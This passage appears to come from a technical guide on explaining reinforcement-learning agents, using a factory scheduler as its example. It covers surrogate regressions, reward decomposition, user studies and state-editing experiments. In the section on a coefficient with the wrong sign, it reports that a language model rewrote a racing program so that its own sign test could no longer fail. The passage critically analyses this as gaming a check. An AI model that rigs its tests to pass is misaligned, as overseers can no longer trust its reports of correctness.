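The figures below are invented. They cover 200 decisions at which the mask allowed only products 5 and 8.

| Demand for product 5 | Product made last | Decisions | Product 5 made next | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 5 | 80 | 72 | 9 |
| high | 8 | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| low | 5 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| low | 8 | 80 | 20 | 1/3 |

Ignoring demand, the agent made product 5 in 82 of 100 cases after having just made it, and in 35 of 100 cases after product 8. The odds ratio is 8.5. This exaggerates the effect of the last product, because the station had mostly been making product 5 when demand for it was high. At each level of demand, the odds ratio is only 3. A logistic regression with both features gives

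$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = -1.10 + 1.10\,(\text{last made } 5) + 2.20\,(\text{high demand})$$

and $e^{1.10}$ is 3. At one level of demand, the variance of the log odds ratio is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. At high demand this is $1/72 + 1/8 + 1/15 + 1/5 = 0.406$, and at low demand it is 0.267. Weighting each level by the reciprocal of its variance gives a combined variance of 0.161, so the standard error is 0.40. The interval for the coefficient runs from 0.31 to 1.88, or from 1.4 to 6.6 as an odds ratio. The data support the setup hypothesis, provided the 200 decisions are independent.

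### Agents that leave nothing to chance

Many trained agents always take the same action in the same state. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) proves that each choice made by one simple learning agent of this kind has a probability of exactly 0 or 1, given the agent's history. When a fitted model gives such an agent's choice a probability of 75%, the uncertainty comes from features the model omits or represents badly. The standard error then describes how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of states.

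A deterministic agent can also make the coefficients impossible to estimate. Suppose it makes product 8 whenever the stock of product 8 is below 0.20. A logistic curve centered at 0.20 with a slope of −100 gives product 8 a probability of 88% at a stock of 0.18. With a slope of −1,000, the probability is practically 100%, which fits the data better, and an even steeper slope would fit better still. Statisticians call this *perfect separation*. The software stops at some huge coefficient with an even larger standard error, so the coefficient is insignificant in the usual test even though the stock perfectly predicts the agent's choice.

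Penalizing large coefficients, as Firth's correction does, keeps the estimates finite. Another remedy is to compare how well the model fits with and without the feature. Developers who have the network can avoid the problem by fitting the surrogate to the network's scores, which reflect how strong each preference is.

The factory record is so small that it would have this problem even if the agent chose at random. A multinomial model of the four products that the agent made, with all 33 inputs and an intercept, has 102 coefficients for 103 decisions. Dropping inputs that are redundant or hardly vary still leaves more than 60 coefficients. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs ten cases of the rarer outcome per coefficient, so product 8's 13 lots would support only one. A usable test needs many more simulated weeks and a short list of features.

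### Decisions that follow one another

The factory network sees only the current state, so earlier decisions should add no information once a surrogate describes that state correctly. A simple surrogate never quite does. If it underestimates the chance of product 5 at one decision, it probably does so for the rest of the run. When decisions come in groups of $m$ and the errors within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an estimate can grow by a factor of about

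$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If the 200 decisions in the example came from two weeks of 100 each, a correlation of only 0.05 between decisions in the same week would multiply the estimate's variance by about 6. The standard error would rise from 0.40 to 0.98, and the interval would include zero. The remedy is to simulate at least several dozen weeks and compute standard errors that treat each week as one unit, for instance by resampling whole weeks.

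Developers can also check whether a surrogate needs history by adding the last few decisions as features and seeing whether its predictions improve. For the factory agent they shouldn't, and if they do, the surrogate is missing something about the current state. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) describes similar tests for the environment, which check how many past steps help to predict what comes next. In hourly data from six people with type 1 diabetes, two such tests rejected the assumption that one, two or three hours of history were enough, but did not reject four. The treatment policy trained on four hours of history also had the best estimated return.

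### Stock and demand

The factory's stock and demand features are correlated, which makes their coefficients less reliable. At a correlation of −0.9, the variance of each estimated coefficient is $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.3, times what it would be with no correlation, and the standard error is 2.3 times as large. Either estimate can easily have the wrong sign as a result. Simulating weeks in which starting stocks vary independently of orders weakens the correlation.

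A regression can also use quantities that are not among the network's inputs, which gives a way to test for criticality itself. Since $C = d/b$,

$$\ln C = \ln d - \ln b$$

If the agent responds to the ratio, a model with $\ln d$ and $\ln b$ as separate features should give them coefficients of about the same size and opposite signs. If the agent responds only to stock, the coefficient of $\ln d$ should be close to zero. The test works only at decisions where demand is above zero. Counting attribution signs could not distinguish a response to the ratio from a response to stock alone.

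### Testing many signs

The factory agent has 33 inputs and eight actions, so there are 264 possible signs. If none of the inputs had any effect, about 13 of the signs would still pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides that level by the number of tests. For the 26 predicted signs counted in the attribution tables, the threshold would be 0.0019, and the invented example, with a p-value of 0.003, would fail. This correction is very strict when signs are as closely related as these. It is better to choose one or two coefficients for each hypothesis in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

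### How well the surrogate imitates the agent

A coefficient describes the surrogate, so it is informative about the agent only if the two behave alike. The usual measure is *fidelity*, the share of states in which they choose the same action. Even a simple rule can have high fidelity. In the factory record, always repeating the last product would match 96 of the 102 decisions that have a predecessor (94%), without using stock or demand. Developers should compare a surrogate with simple rules like this one, on weeks they did not use for fitting, and report its fidelity at changeovers separately.

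In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) extend SILVER, an earlier method that used Shapley values to find a readable policy for agents with two actions. They trained agents on two Atari games with three algorithms, recorded 1,000 episodes of each, and condensed the screen into 16 numbers. They computed Shapley values for these numbers and sorted the results into as many clusters as the game has actions. For each pair of clusters, they picked a state on the border and looked up which action the agent takes there. They then fitted decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to these border states.

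This leaves little data: 36 points for the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 of Road Runner. One logistic model for Ms. Pac-Man had four scores, each with up to 17 coefficients, fitted to those 36 points. In one border state, its best action scored 26.1 and the next best 16.1, odds of about 22,000 to 1. The method selects border states because the agent should be undecided there, so such high odds look like a result of fitting the model to nearly separated data.

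Qian and colleagues drop the border states and fit the surrogate to every state the agent visited, more than 170,000 in one case. They no longer use Shapley values to determine what the surrogate learns from, only to help explain the result. In Ms. Pac-Man, decision trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the agents, while logistic regression earned 74% and 87% of those agents' returns. In both Atari games, the third agent took the same action in every state, so a logistic model could not be fitted, and the surrogates that were fitted matched the agent trivially.

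Linear regression did worst because it predicts the action's number, so in LunarLander it treats the main engine (2) as halfway between the left engine (1) and the right engine (3). Its coefficients describe a push towards higher-numbered actions, so their signs can't be used to check the predicted ones.

Fidelity and return can also rank surrogates in opposite orders. For one LunarLander agent, the decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned 46% of its return, while logistic regression agreed in 73% of states and earned 198%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the agent. Fidelity should come first when testing a hypothesis about the agent, because a surrogate that earns twice the agent's return is clearly behaving differently.

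Both papers also asked people (30 in the earlier study and 50 in the later one) to work out which action a decision tree would take. This tests whether people can read the tree, but not whether it represents the agent accurately. Nobody could have predicted signs for the Atari agents, because nobody knows what the 16 numbers mean. LunarLander's inputs are physical quantities such as vertical speed, so a developer could predict from the reward for a soft landing that a faster descent makes the agent more likely to fire the main engine.

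### Regressing outcomes on disagreement

Regression can also test whether an agent's choices are associated with good results, which is a different question from what drives them. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies on records of 25,370 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy picks one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers kept the training algorithm the same and varied the reward. One reward counted only survival, two added measures of how ill the patient was, and a new one came from a language model's ratings of discharge summaries.

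For each patient $i$, they calculated the average distance $d_i$ between the policy's doses and the doses that clinicians actually gave. They then fitted

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_i + \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\mathsf T} \mathbf{X}_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is an outcome and $\mathbf{X}_i$ contains age, severity of illness and similar factors. (For deaths they used the logistic version.) The coefficient $\beta_1$ doesn't tell us which features make the policy choose a high dose. It describes whether patients did worse when their clinicians departed further from the policy.

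For the policy trained on discharge summaries, one standard deviation more disagreement was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week, compared with 0.62 fewer days for the survival-only policy. The coefficients for death in hospital were similar for the two policies, at 0.48 and 0.50, which correspond to odds ratios of about 1.6.

Tan and colleagues included a policy that picks doses at random. Greater disagreement with it was associated with 0.21 more support-free days and with shock ending 4.2 hours sooner, and both confidence intervals were well away from zero. A likely reason is that a random choice among five levels is on average 2 levels away from a dose of zero but only 1.2 from the middle dose. Disagreement with the random policy therefore partly measures how little treatment a patient received, and healthier patients receive less. Similar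 confounding could inflate the coefficients for the trained policies. The researchers call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, and stress that their analysis does not establish causes.

The same control would be useful in the factory. Developers could fit the same regression to the choices of a scheduler that picks at random among the permitted products. This scheduler might appear to favor products in demand because the mask blocks products that nobody needs. If a coefficient has the same sign for both schedulers, that sign is weak evidence of anything the trained agent learned.

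### A coefficient with the wrong sign

In *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the readable model is the policy itself. A language model wrote a short program that drives a simulated race car and names each intermediate quantity, and the researchers fitted the program's coefficients to one human demonstration. The language model also wrote tests of how the program should behave, before seeing any data from its runs. One test required wheel slip to lower the car's target speed, so the coefficient on wheel slip should have been negative.

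| Round | Measure of slip | Fitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | average wheel reading | +0.17 |
| 1 | wheel reading minus car speed | +3.84 |
| 2 | the same, with negative values set to zero | +6.61 |
| 3 | a compressed version, with positive coefficients ruled out | −0.0039 |

A separate check confirmed that the program calculated the target speed as written, so an arithmetic error did not cause the failures. The first test probably failed because the average wheel reading mostly reflected speed, since wheels turn faster when a car drives faster. But better measures did not change the sign, and after the third failure the language model rewrote the program to rule out a positive coefficient.

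From then on, the sign check could not fail, so passing it was not evidence that the expected sign was right. The coefficients are hard to compare because their scales differ, but one this close to zero may mean that the demonstration gave the car little reason to slow down when slipping. The program's average return rose from 766.5 to 882.0 over the whole process, slightly above the human driver's 871.0. The revisions changed much else, including how the car recovers after leaving the track, so the improvement doesn't show that the constraint was justified. Also, the expected sign came from the language model's general knowledge of driving, not from a reward function.

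### Where coefficients and attributions can disagree

A fitted model can estimate the effect of the last product while holding demand fixed, and it measures how uncertain the sign is. It also reflects the action mask, which the factory study's attributions leave out. However, it gives less certainty about what caused the agent's choices. Like conditional Shapley values, a regression that omits demand can attribute an effect of demand to low stock, even if the network's own slope for stock is zero.

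A single coefficient also averages over states. An agent might respond to product 8's stock only when it is nearly gone, or respond in opposite directions in different situations. A regression without terms for these differences would estimate one overall effect. The slopes at individual decisions would show how the response varies.

Input x Gradient and logistic regression disagree most when the agent is nearly certain. In the factory's second week, product 4's Input x Gradient attributions were practically zero, probably because of saturation, so the features looked irrelevant. A logistic regression fitted to the same decisions, a long run of product 4, would tend towards infinite coefficients, making the features look overwhelmingly important.

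A regression can't estimate coefficients for actions the agent never takes, such as making product 3 in the first week, because the record contains no examples of them. Only attributions are available for these actions.

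## Agents that estimate the value of each reward term separately

Each factory hypothesis includes an objective as well as a feature. For example, low stock of product 8 should favor making it because of the criticality penalty. A matching attribution or regression coefficient shows that the feature had the predicted effect, but developers still have to infer the objective behind it. With reward decomposition, developers train a separate value estimate for each reward term, and the agent chooses its actions by the sum of these estimates. Developers can then look up how much each objective counted for or against a choice.

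### Training one estimate per term

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues set out the method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). The environment returns a list with one number per reward term, instead of the usual single total. After one lot in the factory, the list might be −2.1 for criticality, 0 for the low-stock penalty and −0.3 for setup effort, with the weights already included.

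The agent keeps an estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ for each term $c$. Suppose it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the rewards $r_c$ and arrives in state $s'$. The training algorithm then takes two steps:

1. It adds up the estimates for each action available in $s'$ and finds the action with the highest sum, $a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$.
2. For each term, it moves $Q_c(s,a)$ a little towards $r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)$.

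During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest summed estimate, and sometimes a random one to learn about the alternatives. It updates every estimate as if its next action will be the one with the highest sum, so each estimate is a prediction of what its term will add if the agent keeps pursuing the combined reward.

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this algorithm drQ, for decomposed reward Q-learning. They proved that if the agent stores its estimates in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, each estimate converges to the correct value for the best policy. The proof does not cover estimates made by neural networks.

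### Comparing two actions

To explain why an agent preferred action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, one subtracts the estimates term by term:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

The figures below are invented, for a decision at which the station last made product 5.

| Reward term | Make product 8 | Make product 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | −4.10 | −4.70 | +0.60 |
| Low-stock penalty | −0.20 | −0.35 | +0.15 |
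| Setup effort | −1.40 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| Sum | −5.70 | −5.95 | +0.25 |

The agent makes product 8, because the two stock-related terms together outweigh the extra setup effort.

A full list of differences is hard to take in when the reward has many terms. (The reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten.) Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which has a positive and a negative part. The positive part is the smallest set of terms whose advantages outweigh all the disadvantages:

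$$\text{MSX}^+ = \text{smallest set } M \text{ with } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d, \qquad d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

To find it, one adds the positive differences, starting with the largest, until the total exceeds $d$. In the table, $d$ is 0.50 and the difference for criticality alone exceeds it, so the positive part contains only criticality.

The negative part shows why the positive part can't be smaller. Let $v$ be the total advantage in the positive part after its smallest member is removed. The negative part is the smallest set of disadvantages that add up to more than $v$. In the table, $v$ is zero and the negative part is setup effort. If the criticality difference were only 0.45, the positive part would also need the low-stock penalty, for a total of 0.60. Without that penalty, the setup disadvantage of 0.50 would outweigh the remaining 0.45.

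The short version leaves out real reasons, such as the low-stock penalty, which also favored product 8 in the table. Someone with a hypothesis about that penalty therefore needs the full list.

### Testing whether an objective favored a choice

The criticality hypothesis implies that the criticality difference favors product 8 when the agent switches to it. A difference of +0.60 supports this, and a negative one would contradict it even though the agent made the predicted product. The criticality term was also decisive, because the remaining differences add up to −0.35 and the agent would have stayed with product 5 without it. Without the low-stock penalty, the sum would be +0.10 and the agent would still have switched. This calculation removes a term from only one decision, and an agent retrained without the term might act differently in any decision.

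Term-by-term differences are informative even when both hypotheses predict the same choice, such as another lot of product 5 while that product is still critical. They might show that setup effort contributed 0.50 and criticality 0.02, or the reverse.

One can also test predicted signs using the value estimates for each term. As the stock of product 8 increases, the criticality difference in its favor should shrink. The setup difference isn't predicted to respond directly to stock, but it may shift somewhat because stock affects which changeovers the agent makes later.

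The type of reward an agent seeks doesn't fully explain its choice, although Saulières writes that it is sufficient when rewards are decomposed. The criticality difference of 0.60, for example, could come from low stock or from high demand. Finding out which would still require feature attributions computed for the criticality estimate alone. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) links each part of the reward to the state during training, by learning a minimal set of state factors that is enough to predict that part.

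Separate estimates can also reveal that an unexpected term is at work. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent on LunarLander, with a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, fuel costs and several shaping rewards. They were surprised to find that the shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad almost entirely governed its choices, even near the ground, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. The crash penalty may have favored the same actions, so this doesn't prove that the shaping rewards changed the agent's behavior. It does mean that "it fired the engine to avoid a crash" would have been a poor explanation. (A potential-based term would have shown a difference of zero between any two actions once training had converged.)

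### Estimates for the wrong future

Other algorithms also learn one estimate per term, but their estimates can mislead. Hybrid reward architecture (HRA), for example, updates each estimate as if the agent will do whatever is best for that term alone from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared it with drQ in a small grid world with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs, where they could calculate the correct values. The drQ estimates were almost exactly right, while HRA's were far off.

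HRA's agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. It estimated the value of the gold as if it would fetch the gold next, and the value of the treasure as if it would fetch the treasure next. Taking the treasure ended the run, so by these estimates, staying put always kept both prizes available. The agent chose its actions using the sum of the estimates, so they explain why it walked into the wall, but they were wrong about what would happen next.

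SARSA, another standard algorithm, has a milder version of this problem. It learns the value of the policy the agent follows during training, including random actions that the finished agent no longer takes. An agent trained this way to play a tank game predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy, because its random actions during training had sometimes hit its own side.

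Separate estimates make some errors easy to spot. The expected total of a penalty can never be positive, yet Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive estimates for penalties in an HRA agent. They traced these errors to the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. Checking for positive estimates would also work for the factory's three penalties.

### Beyond Q-learning

Developers have usually had to plan for reward decomposition before training. The factory agent's designers did not, so they would have to train a new agent to use it. Agents trained with the same reward can behave quite differently, so an explanation of the new agent would not necessarily apply to the old one.

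The method was also long limited to Q-learning and its relatives, which choose actions directly from value estimates. Many current agents are instead *actor-critic* agents, which have one network for the policy and another, the critic, for value estimates that guide the policy's training. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) described how to apply the method to these agents in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The critic outputs one value estimate per reward term, and each estimate is trained on its own term's reward. The estimates are then added up to improve the policy.

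The researchers tested the decomposition on soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, in eight simulated control tasks. The basic decomposed version performed clearly worse than the original algorithm, but with two changes it performed slightly better overall. First, soft actor-critic keeps two critics and uses the lower of their value estimates, so the researchers compared the critics' total estimates instead of comparing them term by term. Second, they adjusted the training updates when different reward terms would have changed the network's weights in conflicting directions.

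MacGlashan and colleagues measure a reward term's *influence* by leaving it out of the sum and calculating how much this changes the direction in which training would push the chosen action. A term can have a large value and almost no influence if the agent would receive it whatever it did. For one walking robot, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two points, one at the edge of a pit and the other at an obstacle where the robot got stuck and stood still. The influence figures at the obstacle suggest that the robot preferred standing still to risking a fall.

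They also found a missing input this way. A lander's estimate for the landing bonus stayed flat just before the bonus arrived. The simulator gave the bonus many steps after touchdown, and the state didn't change in the meantime, so the network had no information about how close the bonus was. Adding the time since the craft came to rest to the network's inputs clearly improved the estimate.

The recipe works less well for the factory agent's algorithm, PPO. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that when an algorithm improves its policy using the rewards actually obtained, value estimates are less closely linked to the policy's decisions. A PPO critic also usually estimates only $V(s)$, the value of being in a state, and not the value of each action. Developers with a simulator can get around this second problem, because

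$$Q_c(s,a) = E\left[r_c + \gamma V_c(s')\right]$$

They can try each action for one step and look up the estimates for the state it leads to.

Some recent papers use critics with one output per reward term for purposes other than explanation. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses one to train robots, and *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) uses a PPO critic with four outputs, for energy, delay and two measures of communication quality. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), which trains image generators on three rewards, separate outputs gave better results on every reward than a single shared output. Developers who use these critics already have much of what they need to produce term-by-term explanations.

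The literature on explanation has been slower to change. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, still introduces reward decomposition through drQ. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) write that few methods explain agents with several objectives. Their method groups short stretches of an agent's behavior, trains copies of the agent, each on data that leaves out one group, and measures which objectives each copy does worse on. This links kinds of behavior to objectives but doesn't explain single choices.

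### Estimates fitted after training

Developers can also estimate the value of each reward term after training, without changing the agent. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) did this in *CrystalBox* for two agents that control network traffic. One picks the quality of a streamed video, with reward terms for picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. The other sets how fast a sender transmits data, with reward terms for throughput, delay and packet loss.

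Future network conditions are hard to model, so Patel and colleagues ran the trained agent on recorded ones, sometimes forcing a different first action, and added up the discounted rewards for each term. They then trained a separate neural network to predict these totals from the state and the action. On recordings held back for testing, it predicted every term more accurately, including for actions the agent would not have taken, than two methods that averaged over simulated runs. It also took less than 10 milliseconds per prediction, while the averaging methods took 50 to 250. Training the predictor together with the agent made either the agent or the predictor worse.

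In one example, the video agent picked medium quality in one state and high quality in another with a very similar history. LIME, a feature attribution method, listed the same top features for both actions in both states. The predicted totals showed that high quality would probably cause stalling in the first state but not in the second. Patel and colleagues suspect that other attribution methods would do no better, but this is hard to judge from two states and one method.

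They also used the predictor to investigate why the agent lowered video quality even when conditions seemed good. With a stalling weight of 100, the stalling term was usually the main reason. At weights of 25 and 10, the agent lowered the quality less often in those conditions, and the stalling term was less often the reason.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process for an agent that controls water levels in four connected tanks. A language model reads the reward function's code and rewrites it to return each term separately. A simulator then runs the trained agent forward from the decision in question and records every term at every step, which also shows when each reward or penalty would arrive.

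This would suit the factory well. Final assembly follows predefined schedules, so developers could replay a week from one decision, once with product 8 and once with product 5, and let the agent make all the later decisions. The simulator would give the difference in each penalty directly, without relying on an estimate that could be wrong. If the policy is random, developers would need to average over several replays.

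Developers who have a simulator or suitable recordings therefore no longer have to plan for decomposition before training. But totals calculated afterwards played no part in the agent's choice, whereas a drQ agent's separate estimates determine its choice, even when they are wrong. The totals show whether the choice served an objective, which is weaker evidence that the objective was the reason for it. If a replay shows that product 5 would have earned a higher total reward than product 8, which the agent chose, then the agent made a mistake by the standard of its own reward, and the totals can't explain why.

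### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train extra networks alongside an agent without changing the agent. Each *influence predictor* covers one source of reward, such as the goal or the dangerous objects in a grid world. It learns from the agent's experience by moving its estimate $U_c(s,a)$ towards

$$|r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

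Because influence uses the absolute value, both dangers and goals have high influence. To explain a choice, the system compares the average influences along the agent's path with those along a path the user suggests, then produces a sentence such as "going up feels safer".

The maximum in the formula creates the same problem as in HRA. The predictor for dangerous objects computes values as if the agent will head for one as directly as it can, but a trained agent avoids doing so. The grid-world predictors also used a discount factor of 0.5, while the agent used 0.99. A reward ten steps away therefore has a weight of about 0.90 for the agent but only 0.001 for the predictors, so the predictors' influences, which are not parts of the agent's own value estimate, mostly reflect what is nearby.

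Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested how well the influences matched the agent's behavior. The action with the highest positive influence minus negative influence was the agent's own choice 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was above 0.1. In a more complex game, they trained 15 predictors with the same algorithm and settings as the agent, and the combined influences were within about 3% of the agent's value estimates. That result comes from nine runs of one agent on one map.

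### What people learn from these explanations

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on 124 people at a US university, none of whom had taken an AI course. Participants watched the agent from the tank game make 14 decisions and predicted each one before seeing it. Afterwards, one group saw bars showing the agent's estimate for each of six reward types, another saw *saliency maps* highlighting the objects its estimates depended on, a third saw both, and a fourth saw no explanation. At the end, all participants wrote descriptions of how the agent worked, which the researchers scored.

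Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the advantage for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximize its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight people who noticed that the agent was overly averse to penalties for hitting its own side had also seen the bars, but most of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars didn't notice this.

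Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group clearly improved over time. At three decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. The bars helped at the three decisions involving enemy tanks, which the agent ignored unless there was no other enemy to attack. People who saw the bars also found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps.

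In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could identify which objectives an agent prioritizes, a question closer to the factory hypotheses. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway and three to play Pacman, each with different priorities. They recruited participants online and, after screening, kept 127 in the highway study and 159 in the Pacman study. Participants saw states chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments when the choice of action matters most. Half the conditions also included reward bars. Participants then judged which reward term in each of several pairs the agent prioritized.

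People who saw reward bars were significantly more accurate in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The combination may help when an agent's priorities are close. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, accuracy was 55% with both methods, 44% with bars and random states, and at most 26% without bars.

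Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task favored the bars. They had worked out the Pacman agents' priorities partly from the same value estimates that the bars displayed, so participants could to some extent read the answer from the bars. The agents were also trained with HRA. Septon and colleagues checked that splitting the estimates did not reduce the driving agent's total reward, but this doesn't show that each estimate was correct.

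Alabdulkarim and colleagues instead asked 81 people to predict which way an agent would go in each of three grid worlds. They made sure that everyone's first guess was wrong, so that everyone had something to learn. Of those who saw explanations based on influence predictors, 86% got both later predictions right, compared with 67% who saw the agent's average value estimates, 63% who saw a map of those estimates and 55% who saw no explanation. Only the difference between the influence explanations and no explanation was significant. Only the influence explanations named the dangerous objects, for example "dangerous blue obstacles", so the wording alone could account for much of their advantage.

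These studies suggest that reward-based explanations help people form better hypotheses about an agent's goals, but help less consistently with predicting its next action. None asked people to predict how changing a feature would affect a choice, which is what the factory hypotheses predict. Fischer and colleagues tested no users, so we don't know whether their explanations would help planners anticipate the scheduler. Planners' approval of the explanations would not show that they help, as the Diplomacy study suggested. In Septon and colleagues' highway study, people with reward bars judged the agents more accurately but were no more confident or satisfied than people without them. A better test would show planners states from a new week and ask which product the agent will make next.

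## Experiments that change the state or the reward

Suppose a scheduling network ignores stock and makes product 8 with a probability of 80% when demand for it is high and 20% when demand is low. High-demand and low-demand states are equally common, and stock is low in 90% of the high-demand states but only 10% of the low-demand ones. The decision record will then show the agent making product 8 in 74% of the states with low stock and 26% of those with high stock. The predicted minus sign appears in the record even though stock has no effect on the network's choices.

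An experiment avoids this mistake. Developers take a recorded state, change one feature, leave the others alone and run the network again. The effect of raising feature $i$ from $v$ to $v'$ on action $a$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s,\ x_i \leftarrow v') - \pi(a \mid s,\ x_i \leftarrow v)$$

where the arrow means that the experimenter sets the value. Nothing else differs between the two terms, so only the edit can explain a difference. In the example, the effect of stock is zero in every state. A regression that included demand could find this too, but only if the record contained enough states with low stock and low demand. An experimenter can create them.

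Fischer and colleagues concede that their attribution methods are mostly correlative and can't provide evidence of causal effects. This understates Input x Gradient, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one input, though it doesn't show what a larger change would do. They decided against counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the outcome to differ, because planners want a simple reason for each plan. That reason applies to presenting explanations to planners, and developers can still use such changes to test a hypothesis before they show it to anyone.

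### Claims about Atari agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers rarely ran such experiments. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could refute this.

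"Exploratory Not Explanatory" recommends stating each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, resulting in a certain behavior. The paper tests three such claims with Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state and then redraws the screen to match.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps highlight it, so people have concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways. If the agent recognized tunnels, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the highlighting weakened when they moved the tunnel left and strengthened when they moved it right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not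 restore the pattern. This is good evidence that the highlighting does not show the agent recognizing tunnels, but weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at them, because they measured the highlighting and not where the ball went.

The second claim was that an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, used the displayed score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These edits changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, which supports the part of the claim that the score influenced the agent. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, and its changes were only weakly correlated with the changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27). The researchers therefore could not have used the saliency map to predict which edits would hurt the agent.

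The third claim was that the Amidar agent pays attention to enemies when they come close. In 1,000 recorded frames, two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant link between distance and saliency, but in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, they found no significant effect for any of the five and concluded that any causal effect is very weak at best. But the experiment was noisy. For the enemy that best fitted the claim, the slope was −0.008 in the recorded frames and −0.011 in the experiment, where the p-value was 0.75. If the two slopes are on the same scale, the experiment could not have detected an effect as large as the one in the recorded frames.

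Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are tools for exploration, not explanation. The same seems true of the factory attributions, which can suggest what to edit.

### Editing the factory's states

The last product made is the easiest feature to edit. In a state where the station last made product 5, developers set the input for product 5 to 0 and the input for product 8 to 1, then check whether the agent becomes less likely to choose product 5, as the setup hypothesis predicts. The measure $m_{\text{setup}}$, introduced earlier, averages this change in probability over many states.

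Stock is harder to change on its own because several inputs depend on it. If developers add 50 units of product 8 to the simulated buffer, the stock lasts longer, but the remaining demand also falls and the buffer's fill level rises. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, one that changes more than the experimenter intended. It still tests the criticality hypothesis as a whole, since longer-lasting stock and lower demand should both make the agent less likely to choose product 8, but it can't show which of the two the agent responded to.

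Editing the network's input directly avoids this problem but, like SHAP's use of background data, can create states that could never occur. The definitions of the features rule out the following, for example:

- The stock of product 8 will last two days, yet final assembly needs more of it within 24 hours.
- More units are missing over the next 24 hours than over the rest of the week.
- Every product's stock has grown, but the buffer is no fuller.

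The network's output is arbitrary in states that never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues make the same objection to saliency maps, which blur or mask pixels in ways that never occur in the game. They recommend changing the game's state and having the game render the new image.

In the factory, the equivalent is to edit the final-assembly schedule and let the simulator calculate the inputs. Developers can then change how long a product's stock lasts and its 24-hour demand separately. Suppose product 8's stock will run out in five hours. Moving some of its orders from later in the next 24 hours into those five hours makes the stock run out sooner without changing the 24-hour demand. Moving orders from later in the week to the end of the next 24 hours raises the 24-hour demand without changing when the stock runs out. In both cases, developers should swap the orders with those of a product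 whose stock outlasts both time slots, so that no other input changes.

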